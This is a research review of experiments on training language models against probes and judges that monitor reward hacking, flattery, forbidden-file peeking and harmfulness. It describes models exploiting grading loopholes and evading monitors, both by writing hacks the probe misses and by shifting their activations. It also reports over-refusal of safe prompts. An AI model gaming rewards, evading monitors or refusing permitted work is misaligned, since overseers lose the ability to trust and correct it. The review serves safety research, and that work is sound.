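Reward hacking is a harder test for a monitor than padding. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, and a hack may earn a higher reward than an honest attempt. Training can then raise the reward by making the model either stop hacking or hack in ways the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues carried out 670 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to study which of these happens and how the result depends on the way developers use the monitor's output.

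### Three tasks with a loophole

The model answered without written reasoning. At each GRPO update, it wrote 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems. Training lasted 400 updates, or 200 in the biography task. The researchers ran every setup ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems.

Most of the experiments used a programming task with 992 medium and hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program earns a reward of 0.5 if it compiles and another 3.0 if it passes all the problem's tests. The prompt includes the name of the function that will run the tests, and if a program defines its own function with that name, that function replaces the real one. Wong and colleagues count a program as a hack if it passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones. Nothing in the prompt suggests doing this, and no earlier fine-tuning prepared the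 model for it. Even so, all ten runs without a monitor ended with more hacks than correct solutions.

In the medical task, patients' questions end with a suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer that agrees with a real physician's earns 1.0, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, so the hack is to agree with the patient. In the biography task, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns reward for the share of its facts that are true, the number of facts and the quality of the writing. The loophole is that the number of facts gets double weight. Unmonitored training raised the score for detail from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of true facts fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

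In none of the tasks does the hack earn more than a fully correct answer. It spreads because it is easier to produce.

### A probe trained on other kinds of deception

Developers seldom have examples of a hack before it appears, so the researchers trained the programming probe on examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance that had nothing to do with LeetCode. The probe has the multi-max design that Google tested for Gemini, and it reads layer 22 of 36 in the live model rather than a frozen copy.

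Its AUROC on programming answers was 0.84. The researchers set three alarm thresholds for false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's own validation data, but the rates on programming answers were quite different:

| Intended false positive rate | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 12 points |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 41 points |
| 10% | 88% | 39.7% | 48 points |

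The basic design subtracted 3.0, the full value of a correct solution, whenever the score passed the middle threshold. In most runs, the model still hacked the reward. With the loophole closed, the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model.

### Semantic evasion first, representation evasion later

Wong and colleagues also ran the trained models' answers through the original model to tell semantic evasion from representation evasion. With the basic penalty, representation drift (the change in the probe's score on the same text) averaged −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.12. A shift of that size would lower a hack's score from 0.70 to 0.46, just below the alarm threshold of 0.48.

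The two kinds of evasion appeared in the same order in every run with a probe penalty. Hacking first spread through answers that the probe already misjudged, and the activations began to shift only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. Testing only the finished model would have revealed both kinds of evasion but not their order.

The reward values may explain this. At first the probe misses about half of all hacks, so training can raise the reward by making those hacks more common. Later, when nearly every rollout is a successful hack, the hacks all earn 3.5 before the penalty. Their rewards then differ only by whether the probe flags them, so training acts on that difference.

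The model learned representation evasion even though training used no gradient through the probe. This contradicts earlier work and is in tension with the results of Fel and colleagues, whose original probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90 under the same condition.

The researchers had trained matching probes at five layers but put only the layer 22 probe into the reward, and the shift was mostly local to that layer. Drift was large there, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, while the scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. Probes at layers 9, 27 and 35 would therefore have kept working better than the one at layer 22, at least while they played no part in the reward.

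The penalty may not be the only cause of the drift. A model that trains on thousands of its own hacks may come to represent replacing the tests as a normal way to write a program. A probe for deception would then give hacks lower scores even if it had never influenced the reward. Two other results from the study suggest that the penalty also contributes. Drift did not occur when the probe was used only as a filter, even though some of those models hacked, and it did occur in a penalised run with no hacking.

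### How strong the monitor's signal should be

Wong and colleagues measure the strength of the signal by monitor reward dominance, the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward:

monitor reward dominance = average of |penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|)

The average covers the first 20 updates, before hacking emerges, when about 20% of programs are correct. If every program compiles, the average reward before any penalty is 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.1. A penalty of 3.0 on 10% of rollouts averages 0.3, so dominance is 0.3 / 1.1 = 0.27. Doubling the penalty raises dominance to 0.55. Keeping the penalty at 3.0 but lowering the threshold until the probe flags 40% of rollouts raises it to 1.09, at which point the monitor affects the average reward about as much as the task does.

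The researchers varied the size of the penalty, the threshold and the form of the intervention. A proportional penalty grows with the probe's score, a threshold penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every flagged rollout, and filtering leaves flagged rollouts out of training. The differences are clearest in a group of four successful hacks, which all earn 3.5 before the monitor acts. With a maximum penalty of 3.0 and a threshold of 0.48, their advantages are:

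| Probe score | Proportional penalty | Threshold penalty | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.34 | −1 | left out |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −1 | left out |
| 0.4 | +0.45 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +1.34 | +1 | 0 |

The proportional penalty rewards every small reduction in the score, while the threshold penalty rewards only getting below 0.48. Filtering rewards neither in this case, because the two remaining hacks receive the same reward.

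A weak penalty, on the other hand, may leave hacking profitable. Under a threshold penalty, an honest attempt earns more than a hack on average only if

penalty weight × (share of hacks flagged − share of honest attempts flagged) > share of honest attempts that fail

The penalty weight is the penalty divided by the 3.0 reward for a correct solution. When hacking broke out, the model was solving about 35% of the problems it attempted honestly, so honest work earns more than hacking only if the weight times the difference between the two flag rates exceeds 0.65. In the basic design, the weight is 1 and the difference is 0.41, so hacking earns more from the start, before any evasion. At half that weight, even a perfect monitor would raise the product to only 0.5. At double the weight, the basic probe raises it to 0.82, and honest work earns more.

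This fits the experimental results. Small penalties and high thresholds did nothing to stop hacking, and the model learned the hack despite the occasional penalty, without needing to evade the monitor first. Across the configurations, higher dominance was correlated with less hacking (r = −0.65) and, much more weakly, with more negative drift (r = −0.24). Dominance is therefore a fair guide to whether hacking stops but a poor guide to how far the activations move, since a linear fit accounts for 42% of the variation in hacking and only 6% of the variation in drift.

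### When the penalty takes over

With a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs degenerated until the model returned only wrong answers, often with no real attempt at the task. Wong and colleagues count this as hacking the monitor.

Honest programs can score fairly high on this probe, and most of them fail their tests early in training. Under this design, a failed program with a probe score of 0.4 earns 0.5 − 6.0 × 0.4 = −1.9, while a useless one with a score of 0.03 earns 0.32. If no program in the group is correct, training favours the useless one. The runs that collapsed against a probe had an average drift of −0.62, more than twice the drift under the basic penalty. Only 12 of the 670 runs degenerated, two of them in an experiment with partial credit for programs.

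In one run with the lowest threshold, the model never took up hacking, so the probe's early flags, on about 60% of rollouts, were all false alarms. Over 400 updates the flags fell almost to zero while drift reached about −0.2. The probe became more accurate on the training rollouts because it stopped flagging honest programs, but its detection rate on stored examples of hacks fell from 89% before the run to 48% afterwards.

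That model's answers would not have revealed the change. This was a single run, but it shows that a developer cannot judge a penalty only by whether the bad behaviour disappears. The monitor can lose much of its ability to detect hacks while the model behaves well, and then miss a hack that appears later.

### What filtering does and does not fix

The researchers found no representation drift when they filtered with the probe. Their filter, unlike ProFIL's, also drops flagged rollouts from the group average. It can still favour text that the probe passes, but this pressure was evidently too weak to change the activations measurably.

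Hacking continued, however, where the probe already missed it. If the filter leaves one missed hack and three failed honest programs, the rewards are 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The hack has an advantage of +1.73, so training strongly reinforces it. A filter that removes many rollouts can make this worse, since each remaining rollout has more influence on the update.

More surprisingly, hacking emerged in four of ten runs when the filter used the true labels and removed every hack. This happened because the definition of a hack excludes programs that replace the tests but also solve the problem, as well as programs that replace the tests and then fail their own version. The filter kept both kinds, so the model went on learning to replace the tests. A penalty can counter this because it makes hacks less likely, whereas a filter only withholds their reward. Fel and colleagues also report that removing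 flagged rollouts did not reliably stop hacking.

Filtering works better if it is done before the model learns to hack. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for reward hacking with known true labels, removing hacks from the fine-tuning examples kept hacking near zero throughout later reinforcement learning. Penalties during reinforcement learning also worked, and their effect carried over to other tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, increasing the penalty cut hacking on a separate set of programming problems from 38% to 15%. These results show the best each method can do, because with true labels the model has no probe to evade.

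### Why random errors are harder to exploit

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors at 70% and 90% matched or beat real probes and language-model judges of the same or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to program.

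The rewards alone could explain the result for the 90% monitor. It misses one hack in ten, so a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25, even after false alarms. The 70% monitor is more informative. It flags 70% of hacks and 30% of honest attempts, a difference of 40 points, compared with 41 for the basic probe, so the two monitors give hacking about the same net benefit at the start of training. If the simulated monitor does at least as well despite its lower accuracy, the reason is probably what happens to the errors as the model changes.

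A monitor's error is random if it doesn't depend on anything about the model's answer except whether it was a hack, and systematic if it depends on some other feature of the answer. For example, if hacks come in ten equally common styles, two monitors could each catch 90% of them but affect training differently. The first misses one hack in ten at random, so every style gets an average reward of 0.8 and rewording a hack doesn't raise it. The second always catches nine of the styles and always misses the tenth. The average reward for hacks is still 0.8 at the start, but hacks in the tenth style always get 3.5. Training makes that style more common, and once it has replaced the others, the monitor catches no hacks.

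Real monitors are like the second one. The deception probe missed certain hacks because of how the model represented them, so it would miss the same hacks if the model wrote them again.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied the difference directly by training small models on arithmetic problems with an answer checker that had deliberate errors. A checker that wrongly accepts an answer corresponds to a monitor that misses a hack. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Systematically rejecting some correct answers had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections.

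Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. The word tended to occur in answers written in a style that made the arithmetic worse, so rewarding it also taught the model to calculate badly. With a different word, which was compatible with correct reasoning, the model only lost its incentive to improve, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the harm depends mainly on how often the exploitable pattern appears at the start and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average.

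The checker's initial error rate, by contrast, predicted little about how the trained models turned out. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When the researchers changed it to accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models ended up worse. Using a correct checker at every tenth update was enough to rescue most of the runs that had levelled off, while the runs that collapsed needed it at every second update. Even then, the exploitable pattern remained alongside correct answers in most cases.

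*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty checkers, reaches the same general conclusion, that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. It also shows that random errors can do harm. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, although a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only about four points on a mathematics test at 40%.

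These studies mostly concern checkers that read text, which give the same verdict on a given answer unless someone changes the checker. A probe on the live model has a further weakness, because its verdict on the same answer can change when the model's activations change. Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors used labels instead of activations, so the model could not evade them by changing its representations. They also made no systematic errors. Either property could explain their advantage over the real probe, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

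Adding a second monitor helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Wong and colleagues also trained models against a language-model judge, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In the three runs they examined, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Among judges that had performed about equally well before training, the more capable ones lost less accuracy once training began. Models trained against the best of these solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against the Qwen3 judge. Asking judges to reason before scoring helped one and hurt another.

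### A probe trained on the hack itself

The out-of-domain probe may have been a poor detector of this hack. Wong and colleagues therefore trained an in-domain probe on answers from the first three unmonitored runs, after those models had learned to hack. Its AUROC was 0.98. They then repeated the three runs from the start with this probe as a penalty, and did the same in seven runs with new seeds.

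The probe suppressed hacking in both groups of runs, as the break-even calculation would predict for such an accurate monitor. The three repeated runs showed no drift (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.01), but drift averaged −0.32 in the seven new runs, at least as much as with the out-of-domain probe.

This result is odd because the seed mainly affects the order in which the model is given the problems. Wong and colleagues suggest that a probe prevents evasion only if it targets very specific representations, and that these differ from run to run. There were only three repeated runs, but the two confidence intervals are far apart. If the explanation is right, it greatly limits the method, because a developer would have to let a model learn to hack, train a probe on the results and then repeat the same run. The researchers consider this too expensive for most commercial training.

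It also means a probe can be accurate, stop the hack and still become less reliable as a monitor. Anyone who uses a probe as a penalty needs to measure drift separately.

### Better designs for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They lowered the alarm thresholds, replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones, used probes as filters instead of penalties, and chose more capable judges.

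Easier problems made hacking less common in an experiment on the programming task. Every unmonitored run hacked on the original problems, of which the untrained model solved 20%. On an easier set, of which it solved 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking started about 70 updates later on average. Doubling the length of training hardly changed the result, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hack. When honest attempts succeed more often, the hack has less of an advantage for the monitor to offset.

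The improved designs had mixed success. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with unmonitored training:

| Task and monitor | Basic design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | no reduction in hacking | −22.4 |
| Medical advice, judge | some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did so while lowering medical accuracy by only 1.2 points, although it was a weak classifier with an AUROC of 0.65. At its basic threshold, it caught 18% of flattering answers. At the improved threshold, it caught 75% but also flagged 48% of the other answers. Using such a probe as a filter discards about half of the harmless rollouts, but the model evidently had enough left to learn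 from. A penalty would instead have punished the model for those harmless answers, with the risk of drift seen in the programming runs.

The biography probe shows the limits of this approach. It caught 68% of hacks in tests before training but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack. Filtering and easier subjects made matters slightly worse here. The improved judge eliminated the hack, defined as a biography that scores above 0.70 for detail with less than 20% of its facts true. But the model trained with that judge still wrote biographies in which only 32% of the facts were true, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole.

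Wong and colleagues put the result more strongly in an abstract of the study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, where they wrote that improved designs cut hacking rates across seeds from 70–100% to 0%. The November version reports that some interventions brought hacking down to its level before training, but that none fully prevented it without affecting performance.

### The limits of one small model

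Ten runs per design is more than most studies of this kind can manage, but it still leaves wide margins of error. With the perfect filter, four of the ten runs showed hacking, which is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. The broad contrasts between designs are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Because Qwen3-4B answered without written reasoning, the experiments cannot show what a reasoning model would do. Such a model might infer from its rewards that it is monitored and deliberately change its behaviour. A probe could read activations during the reasoning, which might help it detect a hack early, but a penalty could then change the reasoning as well as the answer. Larger models may find more sophisticated hacks, and Wong and colleagues expect that probes for these hacks could be harder to train.

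Each task also had one known loophole and a reliable way to label every hack. In commercial training, developers may face many kinds of hack at once and recognise only some of them, so they could not calculate how many a monitor misses or use that figure to choose its threshold. They could still measure drift, because that requires no labels for the new hacks, only a copy of the original model, the probe and a set of stored texts.

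## Gradients through the probe, plain rewards and frozen copies compared

Wong and colleagues found representation evasion in models they had trained with a plain penalty, which treats the probe's score as a constant. They did not test how much a gradient through the probe would worsen the evasion, or how much a frozen copy would help. In November 2026 Fel and colleagues compared all three in two reinforcement learning experiments, one with a forbidden file and one with harmful requests.

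### A puzzle with a forbidden file

In the Countdown task, the open model Qwen3.5-9B reads some numbers from a file and combines them arithmetically to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file holds the target itself, and the prompt forbids the model to open it. A rollout that reaches the target after n attempts earns

reward = 0.8 + 0.2/n

Success at the first attempt therefore earns 1, success at the second earns 0.9, and failure earns nothing. The model can get the full reward by peeking at the forbidden file. It can also do so without peeking, because the target is always the lowest number in the range, although this isn't stated in the prompt. Any solution without peeking counts as honest, even one that relies on this pattern.

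The penalty comes from a direction in the activations at layer 19. Fel and colleagues found this direction either with a linear probe or with a difference of means, which is the average activation on bad examples minus the average on good ones. A rollout's score is its highest value at any token, and the software compares it with the scores of the other rollouts for the same puzzle:

penalty = λ × (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

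The strength λ is at most 0.4. It shrinks when the task rewards within a group are similar and reaches zero when they are all equal. At full strength, a rollout that peeks, succeeds at once and scores one standard deviation above the mean gets a total reward of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An honest rollout that needs two attempts and scores one standard deviation below the mean gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

The researchers applied this penalty in three ways: as a plain reward computed from the live model, as the same reward with the gradient through the probe added, and as a reward computed from a frozen reader. The frozen reader was apparently a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, rather than an earlier version of the trained model. The researchers name Qwen3.6-35B in the set-up, although they refer to a "frozen base" in the results. Any advantage of the frozen reader could therefore come from its size as well as from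 freezing it.

Without a penalty, peeking rose from about 15% of rollouts to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. All three real penalties suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and by the end of training the models solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly. These figures are averages over three runs.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The original model peeked in 30% of these puzzles. After ordinary training on Countdown it peeked in 99%, and after training with any of the penalties it peeked in at most 0.4%. The models trained with the frozen reader solved 71% of the chess puzzles honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for those trained on scores from their own activations.

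Filtering stopped peeking in only one run out of three. Before computing the advantages, the software removed rollouts that peeked. The study defines peeking as opening the forbidden file, which the software can observe directly, so the filter appears to have used true labels. If it did, probe errors cannot explain its failure. The perfect filter that Wong and colleagues tested failed because of an incomplete definition, but that problem doesn't arise here, since a rollout either opens the file or doesn't. Filtering may have failed because the remaining rollouts all reinforce opening the permitted file, a very similar action, while nothing penalizes peeking.

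The three penalties controlled behaviour about equally well but affected the monitor differently. Fel and colleagues tested the original probe by running held-out rollouts written by the original model through each trained model. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases a probe flags and the share of good cases it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The original probe started at 0.98. By update 150 it had fallen to 0.57 in the models trained with the gradient, but only to 0.87–0.90 in the others. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case.

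Even the smaller fall matters in practice, since it raises the probe's average error rate from 2% to between 10% and 13%. But the frozen reader's score put no direct pressure on the live model's activations, and the original probe lost about as much accuracy with that score as with a plain reward. Most of that loss may therefore be a side effect of training the model on the task.

These results are more favourable to plain rewards than those of Wong and colleagues. In their LeetCode runs, the activations shifted only once hacking had taken over and differences in reward between rollouts came only from the penalty. In Countdown, the models stopped peeking early, and the training setup switches off the penalty in any group of rollouts with equal task rewards. Countdown can also be solved honestly with ease for the full reward, whereas honest attempts at the LeetCode problems usually failed.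 A plain reward may do little damage to a monitor if it stops the bad behaviour quickly, but more if the behaviour persists.

### The probe's score as a training loss

The harmlessness experiment builds on *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026), which makes the gradient through the probe the main training signal. For each token of the model's reply, the probe gives a raw score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful. The loss is

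probe loss = max(0, 1 + z)

A token with z = 0.5 has a loss of 1.5, one with z = −0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and any token with z below −1 has none. A second term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary requests close to those of the original model. Neither term specifies what a good reply to a harmful request would look like.

Libon and colleagues trained two models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. They used a probe at layer 19 and trained for up to 50 updates. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated method that scores from 0 to 1 how much a reply helps with a harmful request.

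When the researchers kept the probe fixed, its loss fell to zero while the harm score stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had moved in the same direction, so the harmful ones crossed the probe's threshold but remained distinct from the harmless ones. The researchers then updated the probe after every change to the model, by running the same 1,500 labelled replies through the new model and continuing to fit the probe. On 40 unseen prompts, this lowered the harm score from 0.73 to 0.06 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.22 for Llama. Using sixteen nonlinear probes together lowered it to 0.01 for Mistral and 0.05 for Llama.

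At most 1% of the trained models' replies to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Some replies reinterpreted the request, for example by answering a question about bombs with a recipe. Others had no usable content, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text.

The method gave more coherent replies when the researchers applied it to honesty in Qwen3-14B. They pressed the model to contradict what it had stated elsewhere. The share of cases in which it stayed consistent rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 75% with a set of them. The trained model typically challenged a false premise or admitted something the original model had concealed.

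New linear probes still detect harmfulness in the trained models with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The paper's claim that monitorability is not lost refers to this result. But the probe's direction turned by up to about 90° during training, so a developer who kept the original probe as a monitor would need to know how well it still worked.

### Harmlessness with a plain reward

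Fel and colleagues tested this by training the same two kinds of model with the probe loss and with plain rewards. Their rewards use a difference of means between harmful and safe answers. Each token carries a cost for its own harm score and, at a discount, for the scores of later tokens:

cost of token t = z(t) + γ·z(t+1) + γ²·z(t+2) + …

If γ = 0.5 and three tokens have scores of 0, 0 and 4, their penalties are 1, 2 and 4. Training makes heavily penalized tokens less probable, so the model also learns to avoid words that lead into a harmful passage. One version of the reward is computed from the live model's activations, with the direction refitted after every update. The other uses activations from a frozen copy of the original model.

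For each method, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the least harm among those that kept 95% of the model's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts from XSTest that only sound dangerous. The table shows results on prompts they did not use to choose the checkpoints.

| Model and training | Harm score | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
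| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradient through the probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, plain reward from live model | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Mistral, plain reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradient through the probe | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, plain reward from live model | 0.02 | 73% | 0.85 |
| Llama, plain reward from frozen copy | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

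The plain rewards reduced harm further and left the original probe almost intact, but made the models less useful. On the safe prompts used to choose the checkpoints, models trained with the frozen copy refused 14% to 20%, compared with 2% to 10% for those trained with the probe loss. Fel and colleagues describe this as "a few more refusals", which is too mild for Mistral. It left a third of the unseen safe prompts unanswered, up from 9% before training.

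The methods in the table differ in more than the gradient, so the researchers ran a control that added only the gradient. They started with a frozen copy's loss, which reaches the live model only through the live model's word probabilities, then added a fixed probe's loss on the live model's activations. This lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. They also compared using the same probe as a plain reward with training through its gradient. After 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.86 with the plain reward and 0.58 to 0.64 with the gradient, compared with 0.87 in a model trained without any harm penalty.

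Each setting had only one run, but the difference held at every penalty strength tested. The original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86 with the frozen-copy reward and ended between 0.52 and 0.74 with the gradient. Updating the probe during training did not prevent this drop. The drop also means the activations did more than shift together, since a common shift would move harmful replies below the alarm threshold but leave their ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

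The comparison of harm scores is less certain. Libon and colleagues reported 0.06 and 0.22 for the single updated probe, lower than the 0.21 and 0.30 in the rerun. At the original penalty strength, the rerun also reached harm scores of 0.05 to 0.07, on a different set of prompts, but the models then answered only 36% to 52% of the safe prompts. Libon and colleagues reported that their models refused at most 6% of safe prompts. Broken text may explain part of this gap, because it is neither a refusal nor an answer. The rerun also used 32 harmful prompts per update, whereas the original used eight harmful and eight harmless ones.

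Longer training caused further problems for both methods. After 400 updates with the gradient, the original probe's AUROC in Mistral was 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones. The activations had also grown unusually large. The software excluded tokens from training if their activations were more than twice the normal size, so the loss could look low partly because it left out those tokens.

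With the frozen copy, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 in Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 in Llama after 1,000. The harm score stayed at 0.01, but the answers had become moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases that ran to the length limit. Mistral answered only 40% of the safe prompts and Llama 58%. The frozen copy had protected the activations, but training kept changing the text. Such answers earn a good reward because they contain little harm and the reward has no term for usefulness.

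### Five levels of monitoring

Libon and colleagues and Fel and colleagues agree that a new linear probe can still read harmfulness after training through the probe. They reach different conclusions about monitoring because one paper tests the new probe and the other also tests the old one. The five tests that Fel and colleagues propose, which they call levels, make such claims comparable:

| Level | Monitor used after training | What may differ from the original monitor |
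|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | Nothing |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer | The direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the type of probe |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | Also the layer |
| 5 | Another model that reads the input or output | Also the model |

Fel and colleagues' experiment with the image model DINOv2 shows why the middle levels are useful. They applied LEACE, which removes the information a linear probe could use, to the model's representation of whether a bird's background was land or water. At the edited layer, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59. A nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. Anyone who stopped testing at level 2 would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

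The language models did not need the higher levels. After 400 updates with the gradient, linear probes refitted to Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 across layers. A nonlinear probe scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as in a model trained without a harm penalty.

Keeping some original probes at other layers in reserve would not have helped much. The loss acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upward because the gradient also changes the earlier layers that feed into layer 19. By contrast, under the plain penalty that Wong and colleagues used, the shift was mostly confined to the penalised layer.

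A developer also can't tell whether the original probe still works from how far the concept's direction has turned. In Mistral, the difference of means turned by up to 62° with the gradient, but also by about 50° with the frozen copy, where the original probe still worked. Suppose the difference between harmful and harmless activations changes from (2, 0) to (2, 2.4). Its direction has turned by about 50°, but the gap is still 2 for a probe that uses only the first entry.

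A test's results also depend on the texts used and the length of training. The first two rows below give balanced accuracy, and the others give AUROC.

| Training | Texts the probe read | Updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, gradient | Held-out rollouts by the original model | 150 | Original 0.57, refitted 0.97–0.98 |
| Countdown, plain reward or frozen reader | Same rollouts | 150 | Original 0.87–0.90, refitted 0.97–0.98 |
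| Harmlessness, gradient | 1,000 held-out answers from the BeaverTails dataset | 50 | Original 0.58–0.64, refitted 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmlessness, gradient, Mistral | Same answers | 400 | Original 0.30, refitted 0.83–0.87 |
| Harmlessness, frozen copy | Same answers | 400 (Mistral), 1,000 (Llama) | Original 0.85 and 0.86 |
| Harmlessness, Libon and colleagues | 500 held-out BeaverTails answers | Best checkpoint within 50 | Refitted 0.85–0.90 |
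| Honesty, Libon and colleagues | 500 held-out answers from the Liars' Bench dataset | 17 or 18 | Refitted 0.98–0.99 |

All these texts come from datasets or the original model, so the tests can show changes in how a trained model represents existing text, but not whether it has learned to write bad text that the probe misclassifies. To detect semantic evasion, researchers need to label the trained model's own output without the probe.

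### How a blocked concept grows back

Fel and colleagues block one direction in a small linear network, and this example shows why a refitted probe still works. A complete block is the limiting case of a very strong penalty.

Suppose a model has to predict y = c + 0.5u, where c is a feature it should use and u is one it should not. The two features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation is (c, u), and the output layer applies weights (1, 0.5) to it. The developers then block the second entry, so the output layer receives (c, 0). The model now predicts c, so its error is 0.5u.

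The block stops any gradient to the second entry, so training can't repair the error there. But the output layer still reads the first entry, and training can write u into it. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, the first update restores some of the model's dependence on u:

new dependence on u = learning rate × (unblocked output weight)² × lost dependence = 0.1 × 1² × 0.5 = 0.05

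The first entry is now c + 0.05u, while the second still contains the old encoding of u. If the output weights stay fixed, each further update closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten updates the first entry is c + 0.33u, and the model has recovered 65% of its original use of u.

The regrown concept shares a direction with the useful feature, so blocking it again does more damage. In this example, a second block would remove c as well. Fel and colleagues saw the same effect in a small nonlinear network, trained five times with different seeds. A second block soon after the concept grew back lowered accuracy to between 42% and 56%, although 61% was achievable without the unwanted feature.

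A similar but milder effect occurred when they trained the language model OLMo 3 7B not to let agreement with the user influence its preferences. Over 975 updates, the AUROC of the original direction for detecting such agreement fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe remained perfect.

Frequent refitting can instead lead the network to encode the concept nonlinearly. When the researchers recomputed the block every 20 updates in the small network, the concept at first kept growing back linearly. After 600 to 800 updates, the network was using a nonlinear code, roughly the product of u and c. This product has no correlation with u, so a linear probe cannot read u from it, but a later layer that also receives c can recover u. Just before each new block, a linear probe explained only 12% to 27% of the variation in u, while a nonlinear probe explained about 95%. The network's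 accuracy was back within one percentage point of the best possible, even immediately after a new block.

How often refitting must happen to cause this depends on the set-up. In another version of the network, run once, refitting every 20 updates still led to a linear code, and only refitting every 10 or fewer produced the nonlinear one. Libon and colleagues refit their probes after every update, yet the rerun of their method gave little sign of a nonlinear code, even after 400 updates in Mistral. This may be because a probe loss is a weaker constraint than a complete block.

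### When a low score means little

In all these experiments, the researchers measured behaviour separately from the probe's score. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows what can go wrong without that check. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B for 120 updates on programming problems that came with one visible test. A program counted as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test. They did three runs with each monitor and examined 128 final rollouts from each.

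One monitor was a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.775 before training. Training used it both as a plain penalty and by passing a gradient through it. Its average score was about one billionth from the first recorded update to the last, although 95% to 97% of the programs in each run were hacks by the end. The model had not learned to lower the score, which was always close to zero at the position where the training software read it. The researchers had validated the probe at the end of the program, but the software read it later, after an automatically added statement that the model had answered truthfully. The penalty was therefore negligible, and so was the gradient, because a sigmoid is almost flat at such low values. Zhou and Tao accept that this does not test how a properly scaled probe would have performed. The fixed probe of Libon and colleagues is better evidence on that point, because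 its loss started high and fell to zero while the model kept giving harmful answers.

The other two monitors used the model's reasoning rather than its activations. They cut the reasoning short to estimate how early the model had settled on its final program, since hacks tend to appear early. In all six runs with these monitors, the final median score was zero, but the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%, even though the three runs for each monitor differed only in random seed. Some models had learned to get low monitor scores while continuing to hack. With one of the monitors, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average score.

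Zhou and Tao also applied the original probe, at its proper position, to each trained model's activations on its own final programs. A run with 88% hacks received an average score of 0.25, while one with 16% hacks received 0.54. A developer choosing between these two models by probe score would have picked the one that hacked more, and only the hidden tests revealed the difference.

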